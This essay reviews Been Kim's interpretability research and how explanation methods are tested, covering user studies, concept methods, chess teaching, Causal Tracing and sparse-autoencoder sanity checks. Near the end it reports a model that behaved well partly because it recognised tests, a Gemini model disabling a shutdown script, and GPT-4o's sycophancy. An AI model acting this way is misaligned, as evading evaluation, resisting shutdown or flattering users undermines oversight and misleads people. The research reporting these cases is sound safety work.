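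In their user study, 200 people rated dog-breed classifiers on the same five-point scale. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and told the other group nothing. People saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, a list of the training images that had most influenced the prediction, or only the predictions. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Not warned: sound network | Not warned: faulty network | Warned: sound network | Warned: faulty network |
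|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that no explanation led unwarned people to reject the faulty network, and that among warned people only TCAV did. The explanations look slightly better in the median ratings. Unwarned people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated the faulty network one point below the sound one, while people without explanations rated both the same. But a rating of 3 expresses doubt, and a company might still sell a network that its testers merely doubted. TCAV's success with warned people is also less clear, because they gave the sound network a lower rating too, so the gap between the two networks was still one point, the same as without the warning.

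Tests without people help explain these results. TCAV can check only concepts a user thinks of, so to find the hospital tag she must first collect pictures of tags. When the researchers used only ordinary anatomical concepts, such as the wrist, a faulty network's scores looked like a sound network's. Saliency maps highlighted the tag when it was in the picture, but they also tended to highlight it for a sound network that didn't use it. The methods did poorly at revealing a network's reliance on a blurred background, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

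The 2022 result therefore limits the hopeful one from 2020. Explanations can help users confirm a suspicion about something visible, but they are poor at raising that suspicion. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes this. It proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method when the spurious signal is unknown, and argues that some may detect it, though a user would still have to notice it in the explanation.

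Professional experience may not prevent people from misusing explanations. Kim cites *Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020), which observed 11 data scientists using interpretability tools and surveyed 197 more. It found that they trusted the tools too much and misused them, and that few could accurately describe what the tools' charts showed. One tool was SHAP. The other displayed a readable model of the kind that had exposed the asthma rule, so a readable model does not by itself prevent these problems.

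### Explanations that did help

If users often fail to think of the right concept, a program could propose concepts for them. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which Kim also co-authored, presents one called ACE. It cuts up pictures from one class at three levels of detail, groups pieces that produce similar activations in the network, discards outliers and gives each group a TCAV score. For basketball pictures, the most important group showed players' jerseys rather than the ball, which ACE found without anyone having to suspect it beforehand. When the researchers looked at 50 of the training pictures, 48 contained a jersey.

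"Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations" reports two tests of its method, ACE, with 30 people each. In the first, people saw six image pieces and picked the one that did not belong. They were right 99% of the time for ACE's groups and 97% for concepts that humans had labelled. In the second, people chose between pieces from one ACE group and random pieces from the same class, and picked the ACE group as more meaningful 95.6% of the time. They also described the group in one word. On average, 56% gave the most common word or a synonym, such as "human" or "person".

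So people can recognise the concepts and largely agree on what they are. They need to do both to use ACE, but neither test asked them to use the concepts for a task, such as finding a fault. Adebayo and colleagues later tried ACE's first step on their planted signals. It isolated the hospital tag as a separate piece in only 25% of examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

Kim cites a system that warns anaesthetists of hypoxaemia, a dangerous fall in blood oxygen, during surgery as an example of success on a real task. Lundberg, Nair and colleagues, who described it in 2018, trained it on records of more than 50,000 operations. It estimates the risk and shows which factors raise or lower it. They estimated that anaesthetists who now anticipate 15% of such events could anticipate 30% with its help. This is much closer to application-grounded evaluation than rating dog classifiers, since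 the users were doctors and the task was part of their job. But the system gave predictions as well as explanations, and a good prediction could help a doctor even without an explanation.

In *Subgoal-Based Explanations for Unreliable Intelligent Decision Support Systems* (Das, Kim and Chernova, 2022), 105 participants played a game in which a chef must deliver several meals on time. A planning program called Manager Molly advised them. Some players saw only the recommended action, such as "Chop the tomato." Others also saw the subgoal: "Chop the tomato for the salad meal." A third group got an existing kind of explanation that listed every meal the action could serve. For the tomato, these were the salad, the pasta and the veggie burger. The advice to these three groups included errors. Other groups got the same kinds of help without errors, or no help.

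In the unreliable version, the researchers corrupted about 15% of the advice by replacing the right action with one for a later meal. These errors were hard to spot because the action would be useful later. Players in all three groups followed good advice about equally often, but those who saw the subgoal avoided more of the bad advice, probably because the explanation named a meal that could wait. The difference was statistically significant in one of the two games. In a final game without Molly, players who had seen subgoals were the least late with their meals, even if some of their earlier advice had been bad.

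Each group had only 15 players, and results from a kitchen game may not carry over to a hospital. But in this controlled comparison, the explanation, and not just the advice, made people better at the task.

These studies also show that an explanation can be faithful to a model without being useful to people. In separate experiments for the 2020 paper, most saliency methods correctly put weight on a misleading background, yet human testers were unsure what to do about a network that relied on it. An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. The name of a meal doesn't describe how the planner searched for its plan, but a player can check it against the order list. The hypoxaemia system used Shapley values, to which the impossibility theorem applies, but doctors still did better with it.

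This makes it harder to accept Kim's 2021 advice that there is no point in testing a method on people until it passes tests that don't involve them. If a trial shows that an explanation helps doctors, a failed sanity check is a weak reason to take it away. The check matters more when the user's job is to find out whether a model is broken, because a trial that included only sound models would not show that the explanation looks the same for broken ones.

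### Teaching chess to grandmasters

The TCAV paper suggested that concepts from a superhuman network might help people improve their own abilities. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became stronger than any human. Kim was the senior researcher. The study is a good example of what she means by a measurable goal, because it tests whether people can do something afterwards that they could not do before.

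To find concepts behind AlphaZero's plans, the researchers started from positions in which two late versions of the program, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. In each position, AlphaZero searches possible continuations and prefers one. The researchers compared the network's activations along that continuation with those along worse ones, and looked for a vector with few non-zero entries that scored the preferred continuation higher at each step. They treated this vector as a candidate concept.

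Many candidates were useless or already familiar, so the researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions typical of the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. To separate the concept from general practice, they also trained a copy on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
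- **Is it new to humans?** They took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from games between strong human players. They kept a concept only if patterns in the network's activations on AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than patterns from the human games did. This removed another 27.1% of those left.

Fewer than two in a hundred candidates passed both filters. Four of the world's top grandmasters then solved positions typical of a concept on their own, studied examples with AlphaZero's moves, and solved more positions. All four found more of AlphaZero's moves after studying the examples than before. In one position, most players would capture a pawn with a rook on the side of the board where they were attacking. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to regroup on the other side.

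The researchers used concept vectors to choose the lessons, but they gave the grandmasters no saliency maps or concept scores and did not try to put the concepts into words. The grandmasters had to work out the pattern from examples. The test was whether they found the move, which avoids the question of whether an explanation is faithful.

The test is also narrow. It measured whether players matched AlphaZero's choice in selected positions, not whether they won more games. With four players, one person's good or bad day can change the result a lot. The reported gain is relative to the players' own earlier performance, so it doesn't show on its own whether they learned a concept or got used to AlphaZero's style. The random positions dealt with this problem for the student network. The result is best read as evidence that very strong players can learn some of what AlphaZero knows, which is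 roughly what Schut and colleagues set out to show.

### When the explanation is a conversation

A grandmaster who studies examples alone cannot ask about one she doesn't understand. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose that large language models should help people understand them through conversation. In agentic interpretability, the model keeps track of what the user knows and where she is confused, and offers help without waiting for the right question. The user, in turn, learns how the model behaves. Kim and colleagues contrast this with "inspective" methods, such as saliency maps or the study of a network's internal mechanisms, in which a researcher examines a passive model. As an example of the agentic approach, they imagine a version of AlphaZero that learns that a player understands sacrifices but struggles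 with complex positional play, and chooses puzzles accordingly.

Their proposal comes with examples and arguments but no experiment, and they say evaluation is a main difficulty. With a saliency map, a researcher can show the same picture to a hundred people and compare their answers. In a conversation, each reply from the user changes what the model does next, so the user is part of the method. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". Two users with the same question may get quite different explanations, and small differences in wording can change the model's answers even for one user. If one group learns more than another, it is hard to tell whether the method, the users or the course of the conversations made the difference. It is also harder to evaluate conversations with scores that involve no people, which suit work such as making an existing method faster.

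They suggest several substitutes. One is to have another language model play the user, which is quick and cheap enough for development, although the eventual goal is to teach real people. The other proposals depend on what the user wants.

If the researcher wants to improve the model, she can check whether the conversation led to a better one. Suppose the model tells her that it understands a body of code poorly and suggests adding documentation to its instructions. She does so, and its answers improve. Kim and colleagues accept that this test may measure only model improvement, which other techniques might achieve without interpretability, but they argue that knowing how to improve a system is concrete evidence of understanding it.

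If a user wants to learn something from the model, a researcher can test whether the user can predict its behaviour on new examples. For instance, the model's explanation might be that it gives higher scores to answers in flowery language. The user then guesses which of several new answers the model would score highly, and the researcher compares those guesses with the model's scores. When the right answer can't be looked up, the researcher has to measure how well the user does at a further task, for example by checking whether a chess player's rating rises.

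The prediction test seems the most useful of these because it does not depend on whether users feel they have understood. In the caption experiment, people were equally sure of their right and wrong answers, and a fluent, attentive teacher could easily make that worse. The test would also catch unintentional errors in a model's explanations, which matters because, as Kim and colleagues note, models often cannot accurately explain their own behavior.

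It would be much less useful against a deceptive model, which could teach the user to predict its ordinary behaviour correctly and leave out the behaviour it wanted to hide. Kim and colleagues therefore say that their approach may not be the right tool for such models. It relies on cooperation and gives up completeness in return for interaction, so it can miss the behaviours that matter most in a safety audit. For high-stakes uses they recommend inspective methods, including mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal computations. They see one possible role for conversation there. A researcher could question a model while switching off or amplifying parts of its network, and look for contradictions between its account and the effects of the changes. They compare this to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking.

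## How far the field adopted her standards, and the dispute over goals

Kim has given two reasons why so many explanation methods fail. In her letter for *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, at the end of 2022, she blamed a lack of science. Researchers had built their tools by trial and error, following hunches, for example that people would find one weight per patch of an image more intuitive than one per pixel. She wanted this work to continue, but with a science of models to guide it, as biology and genetics guide trial and error in drug development. Her example was a finding from the University of Tübingen that image networks respond more to texture than to shape. Someone who knows this will be warier of a saliency map that picks out an elephant's outline, because the network may be responding to the skin.

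In her alignment talk a year later, Kim said that researchers, herself included, had lacked a goal and had built many tools but found few uses for them. If they had chosen a goal they could measure, they would have noticed years earlier that they were getting no closer to it. She thought they had fooled themselves by assuming that machines think in concepts people already have. She compared the problem to explaining *jeong*, a Korean word for a bond somewhere between liking and love, to someone who knows nothing of Korean culture. Saliency maps describe a network in terms of pixels because people can see pixels, whether or not the network's reasoning can be expressed that way. She still accepted the maps for low-risk exploration if they happened to suit the user's goal.

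Studying models as a basic science can conflict with setting a measurable goal, since basic research often has no application in view. Kim answered in the talk that someone who wants to cure cancer does not pick a gene at random to study. She thought mechanistic interpretability might provide foundational insight, but only if researchers kept in mind what the insight was for.

### Testing claims about a network's insides

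Kim also helped test two methods that mechanistic researchers relied on. One of them, Causal Tracing, is meant to find where a language model stores a fact. In one example, a model given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. When researchers added random noise to the words "Space Needle", the probability fell to 0.001. They then copied activations from the clean run into the noisy one, a few layers at a time, to see which ones restored the answer. A copy that raised the probability to 0.462 would have reversed half of the drop, for a tracing effect of 0.5.

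Other researchers had used such results to choose which layer to edit when changing a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this approach on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, gets right. For each fact and each of several layers, they measured the tracing effect and how well an edit at that layer installed a false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, the two measures should rise together. At layer 6, the usual place to edit, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and in most layers it was close to zero. Layer choice alone explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

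Those percentages need careful reading because the main editing method succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods, models and datasets. They also designed a version of the task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing predicted success somewhat better there, but editing an early-to-middle layer regardless of the tracing results still worked best.

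These findings undermine a common way of confirming that a method has found where a fact is stored, which is to edit there and see whether the behaviour changes. If an edit works almost anywhere, its success is weak evidence of where the fact was, though this doesn't show that Causal Tracing finds the wrong place.

The other method, feature visualisation, is meant to show what a unit inside an image network detects. A program starts from noise and adjusts the image until the unit responds as strongly as possible. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, first showed that someone with access to the network can fake the result. They added a small circuit with a classifier that tells photographs from synthetic images. The circuit passes on the signal of, say, a feather unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a doughnut unit when it is synthetic. Anyone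 who visualises the altered unit therefore sees a doughnut, though the unit still responds to feathers in photographs. They could even make units display the Mona Lisa. When they faked every visualisation in the last layer, the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also devised a sanity check for ordinary networks, since few people will encounter a sabotaged one, and cited the 2018 saliency tests as a precedent. If a visualisation of "cat" explains how a network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. Through the first two thirds of Inception-V1, a standard image network, the visualisations scored close to 0, so the network processed a synthetic cat and a real cat about as differently as it processed a pizza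 and a real cat. Similarity rose in the last third.

Finally, Geirhos and colleagues proved that, for neural networks in general, someone who knows only the inputs at which a unit responds most and least cannot reliably predict whether a new image will produce a response nearer the unit's maximum or minimum. Even a perfect visualisation shows only those two extremes, and many different functions share them. Like the theorem on feature attribution, the proof rules out a general guarantee, but a visualisation may still be informative about a particular network. They recommend using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, which is close to what Kim said of saliency maps.

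### Sparse autoencoders against random baselines

Other researchers also asked for such tests. Matthew Leavitt and Ari Morcos argued in *Towards Falsifiable Interpretability Research* (2020) that the field relied too heavily on intuition and should state hypotheses that an experiment could refute. Stephen Casper, in *The Engineer's Interpretability Sequence* (2023), wanted to judge methods by whether they helped engineers with real problems. These arguments are better seen as parallel to Kim's than as a result of her influence, which is easier to trace in recent work on sparse autoencoders.

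A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to break a model's activations into simpler parts. Single neurons in a language model often seem to respond to several unrelated things. The SAE rewrites the activations $x$ of one layer as a sum of a few directions from a very large set:

$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$$

Here each $d_j$ is a direction, and most of the weights $z_j$ are zero for any given input. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to one concept the model uses. There may be tens of thousands of directions, so researchers usually ask a language model to describe each one from passages that activate it. They then score each description by how well a language model can use it to pick out other passages, or words, that activate the same direction.

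Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, took the randomisation test from the 2018 saliency study, which they cite. They trained SAEs on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. In many settings, descriptions of the SAE features scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained models, especially at the larger sizes. As a control, they fed a trained model fresh noise in place of each word, and the scores fell to near chance.

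As with some saliency maps, the structure may come from the input. Language is sparse because any particular word is rare, and a random network may preserve that sparsity. Heap and colleagues found that directions from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words). In trained networks, directions in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as expected if they represent more abstract concepts. So the SAEs did reveal a difference between the networks, but the usual scores didn't reflect it.

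Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the SAE instead of the model. Despite the title, they cite Heap and colleagues but not the saliency study, so any influence from Kim's work is indirect. They began with artificial data made from 3,200 known directions. Under realistic conditions, where some directions appear far more often than others, three of the four SAE designs accounted for about 71% of the variance in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true directions. The fourth recovered 43%.

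They then turned to real language models, where nobody knows the true directions, and compared ordinary SAEs with versions that had random parts. The random versions nearly matched the ordinary ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts. But the closest matches on both measures came from a "soft-frozen" version, whose directions start out random and can move during training as long as their cosine similarity to the starting point stays at 0.8 or more. That leaves considerable room to learn, because each direction can still gain a component of up to 0.6 along any perpendicular direction.

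Fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. They scored about 0.6 on editing and explained about 60% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for an ordinary SAE. But a version with completely random directions tied with the ordinary SAE at 0.70 on a test of whether a single direction can identify a concept such as positive sentiment. With tens of thousands of directions to choose from, some will fit a concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a critique of the metrics, not a verdict on SAEs.

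A simpler check supports the same conclusion. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. In one large example, the SAEs shared only 30% of their features. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations, but that researchers should not treat its features as a complete list of those the model uses.

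### How many papers test explanations on people

The field has adopted tests without human participants more widely than tests with them. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers on explainable or interpretable AI. Only 253 had phrases in their titles or abstracts suggesting that people had helped evaluate the method. The researchers read these 253 papers and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, reported a study with human participants.

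The true share is almost certainly higher. The search terms paired words such as "human" or "user" with "experiment", "test", "evaluation" or "feedback", but left out "study", so the search could miss a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". The total also includes any paper with "XAI" in its abstract, even if it makes no claim about human understanding. Some of these papers would not need human subjects under Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule that the evaluation should match the claim. Suh and colleagues reply that even if they had missed nine out of ten studies, the share would be only 7%.

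Smaller surveys that examined papers more closely found higher rates of user testing. Suh and colleagues cite a survey by Nauta and colleagues of 300 papers from leading conferences, in which one in five tested explanations on users and one in three offered only anecdotal evidence. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), which did search for "user study" and "participant", identified 97 core papers. For leading conferences, one in five is probably a better estimate than 0.7%, but it still means that most papers didn't test their explanations on users.

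Many of the studies were also weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not say how many people took part, and some used only two or three experts. Many asked participants little more than whether they thought the method was explainable, or which of two explanations was better when one was obviously bad. Kim had already dismissed such questions as uninformative. Suh and colleagues use Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability, which refers to a human, but they describe a field that seldom checks whether people understood.

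### What interpretability is for

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, would avoid much of this testing by not explaining black boxes. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2019), she argued that people should use models that are readable by design. An explanation added afterwards can be wrong about the model, a risk that a short rule list avoids because it is itself the model. The asthma case supports her, and for tabular data like those hospital records a readable model may be almost as accurate as a black box, but nobody has yet built a rule list that can do what a large language model does. Kim cautions that readability also depends on the reader and the task, as her growing decision trees were meant to show. Suh and colleagues add that experts can be vastly overconfident about how well they understand methods they helped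 to design.

Many mechanistic researchers argue for understanding networks first and finding uses later. One commenter on the DeepMind post discussed below asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict how their theories would change the world before they had invented them. On this view, demanding a measurable goal at the start would rule out the most important discoveries. This is a serious objection to Kim's talk, but less so to her letter, which asked for this kind of science.

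Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team used to be on the side of basic understanding. At the end of November 2025 it announced a change of course in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Neel Nanda, Josh Engels and colleagues. The team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and now starts from a "North Star", a real goal that would help make advanced AI safe. It then picks a proxy task that can be measured on today's models and should show progress towards that goal. Nanda (2025) presented the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

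The team's main evidence was its own work on SAEs, which took up much of 2024. It had judged progress by how accurately an SAE could reconstruct activations with few directions, but later could not say what a better score meant. It learned far more from testing SAEs on tasks. For instance, it had expected classifiers built on SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but they mostly did not. The team still considers SAEs good for discovering things nobody thought to look for, but has made them a lower priority. Kim had said nearly the same about saliency maps two years earlier, and she too admitted that a measurable goal would have saved time. The post names her among about ten people who made these points first and influenced the team. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field, lists her under pragmatic interpretability.

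The post's leading example comes from Anthropic. Its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared to behave perfectly in the company's existing alignment tests, partly because it detected that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction in its activations associated with that detection, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. SAEs did no better at this than the simpler technique. In another case, DeepMind's team read its Gemini model's written reasoning and changed the prompt to find out why the model sometimes disabled a shutdown script. The cause was confusion about which instruction took priority, and the model always complied once the prompt made this clear.

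The post also describes the different approach of Jack Lindsey, whose team at Anthropic did the Sonnet work. He prefers to follow his curiosity until he understands what is going on, and finds measurable tasks useful mainly as a final check. DeepMind's team calls his group unusually successful and accepts that undirected science may produce the biggest breakthroughs. It argues only that too many researchers already choose that kind of work because they enjoy it. It recommends a time limit on exploration, after which the researcher must show that an insight helps with some task. Neither side wants to skip testing, so the remaining disagreement is largely about when to do it.

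In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a linguist and computer scientist at Stanford, is more optimistic about what the field has already done. He argues that neural networks ought to be easier to understand than living things because people designed and built them, and biologists have not given up. In response to the claim that interpretability never improves models, he cites a 2013 attribution method that helped its inventors find a record-breaking image classifier, and later discoveries inside language models that led to better designs. Some of his other examples depend on a generous definition of interpretability that includes informal analysis of how networks behave. But he concedes the point that matters most to DeepMind's team, that safety gains have come mostly from testing behaviour and adjusting training. When GPT-4o became extremely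 sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from its answers and fixed it without, as far as the public knows, finding any circuit responsible.

Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, offers a more radical defence. His *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that researchers, himself included, turned to tools such as SAEs because they had misread the evidence that networks are tangled, some of which he had helped to produce. When he retrained an old image network with ordinary improvements to its architecture, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret, up from almost none. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90% of neurons have one main function and only 2–4% remain unexplained. He thinks many apparent oddities developed naturally, as when a neuron that detected the letters "iy" went on to detect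 "diy" and then "do it yourself".

If he is right, researchers can study neurons directly and much of the trouble with SAEs no longer matters. Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job, and treats them as a rough guide. Meeting Kim's standards would also require running the same audit on a random network, since Heap and colleagues showed that descriptions can look good even when the network has learned nothing. It would also require showing what someone can do with a legible neuron, such as predict or repair a failure.

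Kim and Nanda discussed their goals with Conor Griffin in *Explaining AI explainability* (2025), an interview published a month before the DeepMind team announced its new direction. Both wanted their work to give ordinary users more power over AI systems, and neither was attached to a technique for its own sake. Nanda reported that linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, had worked "dramatically better" than SAEs at detecting harmful requests.

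Nanda and Kim differed in their main reasons for wanting to understand models. Nanda's main concern is that advanced systems might deceive people, and he wants to look inside them because deception is harder when someone can see your thoughts as well as your words. He also sees value in monitoring the reasoning a model writes out before it answers, since a model would probably need to write out its reasoning to carry out a difficult and dangerous task. Kim was more doubtful that such text reveals how a model thinks. She called machines "a weird animal" with a different upbringing, and saw no reason to expect their thoughts to be in human language.

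Kim sees that strangeness as a reason to teach people new concepts, as in the chess study and the agentic interpretability she proposed with Nanda and others. Nanda regards that proposal as mainly her idea and doubts that catching deceptive models is its strength, a limit that Kim and colleagues acknowledge in the paper. Kim's and Nanda's different aims call for different measurements. The Sonnet experiment succeeded once subtracting a direction exposed the hidden behaviour, whether or not anyone could say what the direction meant. By Kim's measure, a method has not yet succeeded if its users know no more than before.
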